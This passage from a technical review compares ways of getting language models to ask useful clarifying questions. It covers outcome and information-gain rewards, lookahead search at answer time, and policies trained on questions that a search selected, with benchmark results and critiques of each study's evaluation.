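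### Rewarding the value of the answer

All of these schemes treat information as an easier-to-measure substitute for success. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, instead argues that most missing details don't matter much, so the assistant should learn which ones do from a reward for the final product.

The test task is writing a prompt for an image generator. The researchers start from a very detailed description of a photograph and have a language model split it into separate details, each with a yes/no check such as "Is the car red?" They hide between 1 and 15 details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own. A judge, also a language model, applies the checks for the hidden details to this text. The reward is

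u = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i,

where the sums run over the hidden details, c_i is 1 if the final description satisfies the check and 0 if not, and w_i is the weight of the detail.

Rewarding only the end result still takes the value of each question into account. As with the four Annas, these values add up over a conversation. Here, their sum is the expected final result minus what the assistant could have achieved from the request alone. That starting point is the same for every attempt at a request, so subtracting the group's average removes it. A model that maximises u therefore maximises the total value of information, as long as it makes near-optimal use of the replies when it writes the description.

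Each question in a conversation still gets the same credit. The method compensates by comparing groups of 32 attempts per request instead of five, and by using a reward with many possible values. If every τ²-Bench task were equally hard, the larger groups alone would reduce the share of groups in which the untrained 7-billion-parameter model always fails from 54% to 2%. Using them requires more than six times as many conversations.

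The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 290 requests and tested it on 78 others, allowing it one question per hidden detail. The trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as the untrained model's 14.8%, so almost all of the improvement came from asking questions and using the replies.

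Then 76 people used both versions. Each person saw a photograph, described it in their own words and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The trained model's descriptions and the images generated from them were closer to the original. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per image instead of 4.90, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. These results count in the method's favour because few other methods in this field have any evidence from real users.

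The questions got about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer. In total, people read and wrote 267 words per round instead of 195. Training fixed the number of questions but did not penalize their length, so one would expect the model to pack several questions into one. The word counts alone can't prove this, since a question may also be longer because it is explained better.

The reward also measures value less well than the argument suggests. Training gave every hidden detail the same weight, so u was the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered. The researchers report that weighting by importance would have changed little, since the two versions correlate at 0.985 or above. But they were more likely to hide important details, which must have left out many of the trivial ones. In effect the reward counts recovered facts, like Huang and colleagues' reward for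 professional writing, except that it counts them in the finished product, so a fact that the user states and the assistant then forgets earns nothing.

The researchers trained a second version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, hoping that it would learn to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. Giving every detail equal weight may also explain why this training didn't help, since it leaves the model little to gain from the order of its questions.

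Neither version learned when to stop. When allowed to choose, both usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training had always fixed the number of questions, so the model never practiced deciding when to stop. As with CIGAsk, the reward improves the questions, but the model needs another signal to learn whether to ask.

### Measuring task impact in advance

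In software engineering, running 32 attempts for each request takes a lot of compute, because a single attempt can take a coding agent dozens of steps. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, ICML 2026) first measured how missing information affects success, then built that effect into the reward. Its questioning model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters.

The experiment began with 500 real reports of software problems and a classification of the information such reports leave out: error messages, expected behaviour, implementation details, outside references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions. GPT-5 rewrote each report to omit some of this information. A coding agent then tried to fix 700 of the rewritten problems without asking questions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete reports.

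The researchers used Shapley values to divide this loss among the kinds of information, as Ding and colleagues did for medical facts. Error information had the highest mean absolute value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and outside references (0.036). The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order only as a trend.

They also argue that the facts people most often omit aren't the ones that matter most, but their numbers conflict. In their table, error information is missing from 65% of badly underspecified reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while their discussion swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most important kind and the kind people omit most often, and a simple count of omissions would have identified it.

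The second part of the reward depends on whether the user can answer the question. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be useful, but hardly anyone who reports a bug would know it. The researchers count a question as answerable if the complete report contains the information and the shortened report doesn't. Other rewards discourage repetition and encourage variety.

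CLARITI asks all its questions at once, before the coding agent starts, and GPT-5 answers them using the complete report. With CLARITI's questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of the problems, matching its result with GPT-5's questions. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 5.1. However, GPT-5 had no training for this task. It also wrote the shortened reports and played the user, so people might respond differently.

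Rewarding the likelihood gain on the text of the complete report would favor different questions. This gain adds up the surprise of every token, so a 200-line error log would count for far more than a version number, even when the version number determines the fix. Dividing by the report's total length wouldn't change that proportion. However, an information reward needs no separate test of whether the user can answer if the simulated user knows only what a real user would, because "I don't know" reveals nothing and earns about zero.

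### Which approach fits which task

Rewarding task success directly should work best when the final product can be partly right, when attempts take little enough compute to run in large groups, and when the model already makes good use of what it is told. Image prompts meet all three conditions, and many writing tasks probably do too. In these cases an information reward adds little, and its scorer may drift or the model may learn to exploit it.

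An information reward is easiest to justify when the result is all or nothing and the model seldom succeeds, as with making a booking or finding a figure in a table. It should count most early in training and less as the model starts to succeed. Adding it to the outcome reward with a small fixed weight is enough to achieve this, and for a single kind of task, a few trial runs can be enough to choose the weight. Training on a mixture of tasks requires separate normalisation, because no single weight will suit gains of very different sizes. With separate normalisation, a gate is useful if many groups have equal results at first and few do later.

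Training on information gain alone suits a model that only asks questions, if the reward is based on the true goal and another system acts on the replies. Measuring impact in advance, as CLARITI does, makes most sense when each attempt uses a lot of resources and requests keep omitting the same kinds of information, because one round of measurement can then serve many requests.

These are predictions more than findings. The October 2026 paper compares its assistant only with the untrained model, and neither its results nor CLARITI's comparison with GPT-5 shows how an information reward would have performed on the same task. A fair test would use the same compute for both approaches, for example by comparing 32 attempts per request using the task reward alone with fewer attempts using both rewards.

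Developers have to deal with the number of questions separately, whichever reward they choose. CIGAsk needed labels to learn when to ask, Deng and colleagues' agent did better with more questions than the clarifier chose to ask, and the image assistant stopped too soon. A penalty for each question, like the 0.1 in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task, puts the user's effort on the same scale as success. The model can then learn to stop when it expects the next answer to add less than the penalty, but only if training lets it choose how many questions to ask.

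## Searching for a question at answer time or training a policy to ask

The methods described so far change a model's weights so that it writes better questions. A program can instead leave the model unchanged, compare several possible questions at each turn and ask the one with the highest expected information gain. Developers can use this on a new task without training the model first. But each question takes more computation, and the quality of the choice depends on the program's list of what the user might want.

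### One turn of search

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a search that works with existing language models. Each turn has six steps:

1. The model lists intents that fit the conversation so far.
2. A program discards intents that contradict an earlier reply and gives the rest equal probabilities.
3. The model proposes several questions, each with a fixed set of possible replies.
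4. For every question and every intent, the model predicts how a user with that intent would reply.
5. The program calculates each question's expected information gain from these predictions.
6. It asks the best question and adds the reply to the conversation.

The table applies steps 4 and 5 to the request to clean up a spreadsheet. The middle columns give invented probabilities that a user with each intent would answer "yes".

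| Question | Remove duplicates | Tidy formatting | Delete old entries | Correct spelling | Expected gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the sheet end up with fewer rows?" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| "Is the problem in the entries?" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| "Do you need it today?" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average probability of a "yes" to the question about rows is 0.5, so the reply has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the intent would reduce that to 0.29 bits, so the question's information gain is 0.71 bits. The reply to "Do you need it today?" also has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the intent wouldn't reduce it, so the question provides no information about the intent.

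Searching over these three questions and four intents takes 12 predictions, and a turn with 5 questions and 20 intents takes 100. A trained policy writes its question in a single generation. Search is less demanding than the number of predictions implies, because each one is only the probability of a short reply, and they can run in parallel. But the model also has to write the intents and candidate questions, and check each new intent against all the earlier replies.

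Active task disambiguation, a method from ICLR 2025, simplifies step 4. It samples possible solutions to an ambiguous task, treats them as equally likely and looks for the question that divides them most evenly. As Choudhury and colleagues point out, this assumes that the intent fully determines the reply. The method therefore can't detect when the reply to a question, such as "Do you need it today?", has nothing to do with the intent.

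### Results of looking one step ahead

Choudhury and colleagues tested their search on Twenty Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things. The six models asking the questions had no list of the possible answers. The table averages the success rates over the 18 combinations of model and category.

| How the question was chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Model writes it directly | 30.3% |
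| Model reasons first, then writes it | 39.5% |
| Model picks from the candidate questions by its own judgement | 38.6% |
| Most even split of the listed items | 55.4% |
| Highest expected information gain | 70.7% |
| The same, using the model's raw guesses as the belief | 26.8% |

Writing out the calculation matters, because a model that saw the same candidates but judged them itself did little better than one that wrote a question directly. Search also depends heavily on the belief. In the last row, without step 2 and the prompts for a varied list, search did worse than no search at all. Part of that loss may come from the final guess, which relies on the same belief.

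Some of the raw guesses contradicted the conversation. GPT-4o-mini still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after an answer had established that the person was male. The guesses were also too concentrated, and most of the 200 samples named a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer.

Search helped less when the hidden intent was a user's taste in films. The model asked each of 200 simulated users five questions, then recommended ten films for the user to rate. Choosing questions by expected information gain improved the ratings somewhat, most clearly when the user and the questioner came from different model families. Choosing the question with the most unpredictable reply did not improve them over writing a question directly. A reply can be unpredictable without revealing anything about films, such as the answer to a question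 about someone's favourite ice cream flavour.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, avoided most of the predictions in a version of the board game Battleship. One player looks for hidden ships on an 8-by-8 grid and can take up to 40 shots and ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes/no questions. A language model translates each candidate question into a short Python program. Running the program on a sample of possible boards gives the reply for each board, so ten questions take ten translations regardless of the sample size.

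Searching over up to ten candidate questions raised the expected information gain by as much as 0.227 bits per question. It also nearly eliminated questions whose answers already followed from the game so far. These had made up 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models. But the score for finding ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03 for Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o. Grand and colleagues suggest that these models couldn't use the answers to choose good shots.

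Their full method therefore also calculates the most promising shot from the updated belief and decides whether to ask or shoot. It asks only if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the reply is higher than the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 50% chance and a question would raise that to 60% on average, the program asks, because 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If the question would raise it only to 52%, the program shoots. This rule needs neither labels nor training to decide when to stop asking.

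In Battleship, the full method raised Llama-4-Scout's score from 0.367 to 0.764, above the 0.716 that GPT-5 reached by itself, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. In the game Guess Who?, calculating both the questions and the moves raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72%. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from calculated questions or shots in Battleship, so today's stronger models may gain less than Llama-4-Scout did.

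### When the best next question is the wrong one

A one-step search can fail when facts matter only in combination. For example, a traveller needs an adapter if their plug doesn't match the sockets at their destination. Suppose the assistant may ask two questions, and its belief covers only whether the traveller needs an adapter, "yes" or "no". It could ask whether the traveller needed one on their last trip, and the reply would match the right answer for this trip in 70% of cases.

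| First question | Gain from its reply, bits | Total after the best second question, bits | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you need an adapter last time?" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 70% |
| "What kind of plug does it have?" | 0 | 1 | 100% |

A one-step search asks about the last trip. With one question left, asking about only the plug or only the destination is useless, so the search never reaches the answer. A two-step search finds that knowing the plug makes the question about the destination decisive.

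Listing whole situations, such as "British plug, going to France", would also solve this problem, because asking about the plug would then gain 1 bit immediately. But as with scoring the goal in training, a question about the suitcase's colour could then look just as useful. The problem should be rare in ordinary guessing games, since the model can nearly always write another question that splits the remaining items fairly evenly.

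The computation grows quickly with each extra step of lookahead. Five questions with two possible replies each lead to ten possible next turns. If each reply rules out half of the remaining intents, 10 of the original 20 are left in each of those turns. Scoring five new questions in every turn then takes 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 more predictions, and a third step takes another 2,500.

Uncertainty of Thoughts (2024) searches such a tree exhaustively to a fixed depth and credits each question with the information gained further down. It reduces the number of model calls by using a single call to write several questions and sort every remaining candidate into "yes" or "no" for each. Even so, three questions per call and a depth of three require up to 259 calls on the first turn, according to a formula in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*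 (Chopra and Shah, 2025).

Chopra and Shah explore only part of the tree. Their program makes ten passes per turn. In each pass, it follows a branch that has scored well or that it has rarely tried, continues at random for up to three levels, and records the information gained. The ten passes take at most about 30 calls. After a successful conversation, the program adds a bonus to the questions that led to the answer and applies that bonus for later users with similar problems.

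The table shows their results on a troubleshooting task with 153 known faults and up to 20 turns. The last column counts the calls made to write questions.

| Method | Success, Llama 3.3 70B | Success, GPT-4o | Calls per conversation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes each question directly | 21.6% | 43.8% | – |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.8% | 59.5% | 44.6 |
| Partial search | 62.7% | 74.5% | 5.2 |
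| Partial search with bonuses | 68.0% | 72.5% | 4.0 |

The number of calls is so low partly because all conversations share one stored tree, so later users get questions the model wrote for earlier ones. A help desk with a fixed list of faults could reuse questions in the same way. When the model had to guess the possible faults itself, most of the advantage disappeared. The partial search with bonuses succeeded in 28.8% of conversations and Uncertainty of Thoughts in 28.1%, a difference of one conversation out of 153. The partial search used 5.1 calls, compared with 11.4 for Uncertainty of Thoughts.

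Chopra and Shah report even higher success in medical diagnosis, up to 99% on a set with five diseases. But their prompt for yes/no conversations told the simulated patient to name the disease as soon as the doctor asked about its symptoms, so those results are little evidence of the quality of the search. Chopra and Shah also didn't vary only the search depth in any of these tests, so it isn't clear how much looking ahead contributed.

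### Choosing a question with the answer in hand

Auzina and colleagues also used search in a preliminary test on Twenty Questions. The model asked whichever of eight questions would most raise the log-probability of the secret word. Success rose for all three models they tried, which had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The program needs the secret word to produce and score the eight answers, so the result supports the reward but doesn't provide a usable method. A usable method would have to average the gain over all the words the model considers possible, which gives the expected information gain if the model's beliefs are calibrated.

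Knowing the word also makes the test easier than it looks. If the word is "piano" and one of the eight questions is "Is it the piano?", that question will usually have the highest likelihood gain, so the program picks it, even though questions that name a single item are usually poor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting lucky guesses instead of questions that were good before anyone knew the reply.

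### Training on what search finds

During training, the developer knows the correct answer and can use it to select examples. Chi and colleagues did this with CLARINET, a system for finding half-remembered books. They identified the question whose answer would move the right book furthest up the ranking, then trained a model to write that question from the current ranking and conversation. The trained model found the book more often than a search that chose questions by expected information gain. But the search relied on probability estimates that misled it as replies accumulated, so the result doesn't show that a trained model would beat a search with better estimates.

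Mazzaccara and colleagues (2024) don't need the true answer in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, because their preference pairs depend only on how well each question divides a known list. According to Choudhury and colleagues, this method also relies on the assumption that the item determines the reply. That assumption does little harm with clear-cut questions about animals or tools, but pairs made the same way for film tastes could teach a model to ask irrelevant questions, such as ones about ice cream.

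Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, select training questions for open requests such as "Give me some gift ideas", where there is no list. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Five different language models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy.
2. Another call judges whether the request lacks essential information. If this judgement conflicts with the entropy, a further call decides.
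3. If the request needs clarification, a model writes three questions, each with an invented reply from the user.
4. The five models answer the request again with each question and reply added, and the pipeline keeps the question that lowers the entropy most.

The pipeline takes up to 5 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 15 = 25 calls per request. Yang and colleagues used the questions it selected to train an 8-billion-parameter model, first by imitation and then with GRPO, which rewarded agreement with the pipeline's decisions. The trained model needs one call per request.

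Selecting questions by entropy made a large difference. Yang and colleagues compared two models trained by imitation alone, one on questions that the pipeline had ranked by entropy and one on questions it had not. Ranking raised the share of questions about the right missing detail from 43% to 55% on one benchmark, from 51% to 72% on another and from 45% to 62% on the third. It did so even though the entropy measure doesn't use a true intent. The model that writes a question also makes up the reply, so a question can score well simply because the invented reply is very specific.

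They also ran the pipeline itself on the three benchmarks, so we can compare computing a question at answer time with training on the same computation. "Decision" is the share of requests on which the system correctly chose whether to ask, and "detail" is the share of questions that were about the right missing detail.

| Benchmark | Decision, pipeline | Decision, trained model | Detail, pipeline | Detail, trained model |
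|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 72.0% | 81.9% | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| IN3 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 68.4% | 63.2% |
| CLAMBER | 59.6% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 63.7% |

The trained model did better in five of the six comparisons with a small fraction of the calls. The exception was IN3, a benchmark with only 108 requests. The pipeline's output on any one request is noisy, but the model learned from 10,000 such outputs, which is a likely reason it did better overall. The entropy and the separate judgement disagreed in 52% of those examples.

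The comparison is limited because the scores measure agreement with reference labels, not whether the user got a better answer, and each system asks at most one question. The pipeline also relies on one invented reply per question, whereas a full search averages over the replies different users might give. A better test would compare Choudhury and colleagues' search with a policy trained on its choices, using the same model and users.

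### Cost, new tasks and faulty beliefs

How often a task comes up largely determines which approach takes less computation. Yang and colleagues' pipeline used about 5.7 million tokens per 1,000 training examples, or about 57 million for the whole training set. Running it on users' requests would take about as many tokens per request as it used per example. The trained model would therefore save as many tokens as were used to create its data after roughly 10,000 requests, and would offset the computation for training somewhat later. A popular assistant would reach that number quickly, but an internal tool that handles a few hundred requests a year would take decades.

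Search adapts to a new task as soon as the model can list plausible intents and predict replies, which isn't always easy. Grand and colleagues wrote by hand the program that samples Battleship boards, and few real requests have such clear rules. A trained policy needs no list, but it may have learned habits that suit only its training tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on IN3's examples, it made the right decision on 90% of IN3 requests but only 56% of CLAMBER requests. The model that imitated questions from the full pipeline, whose examples cover more kinds of request, reached 85% on IN3 and 62% on CLAMBER.

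Policies can also generalise well. Auzina and colleagues limited training games to 20 questions, but their larger model kept improving when allowed 50, where it led the outcome-only model by 26 points. Its success rate also stayed between 31% and 38% when two larger models replaced the simulator it had trained with, so it hadn't merely learned that simulator's quirks.

Both approaches work less well when the belief is too confident. Yang and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from five models. In IN3, 88% of the requests are labeled as needing clarification. One model's answers varied enough to flag 34% of them, while the five models' answers flagged 73%. But using several models can flag too many requests. It flagged 78% in ClariLM-test, where 62% need clarification, and 61% in CLAMBER, where half do.

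Choudhury and colleagues give all the listed intents equal weight, which prevents a few from dominating but discards knowledge about the user. In the example of the four Annas, "Is it the first?" was the better question because the user writes to the first Anna most often. With equal weights, the program would estimate an information gain of 0.81 bits for that question and 1 bit for "Is it the first or the second?", so it would ask the worse question.

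Search can exploit errors in its own estimates too, because the question with the highest estimate is often overrated. If five questions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the highest estimate will be about 0.12 bits too high on average. This bias grows with the number of candidates. Search also doesn't prevent leading questions if the model predicts that every user will correct a false suggestion.

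A search program selects among questions from a model with fixed weights, so these errors don't make the model's beliefs worse in later conversations, as they can when a policy is trained on its own beliefs. But if developers then train a policy on the selected questions, it learns whatever mistakes the search made consistently.

Developers can also combine the approaches, with a trained policy proposing questions and a search program choosing among them. Choudhury and colleagues expect improvements to the model to complement their search. But the combination helps only if the policy proposes sufficiently varied questions. If training has made its five candidates nearly identical, a search that makes 100 predictions will choose much the same question as the policy would have generated in one attempt.
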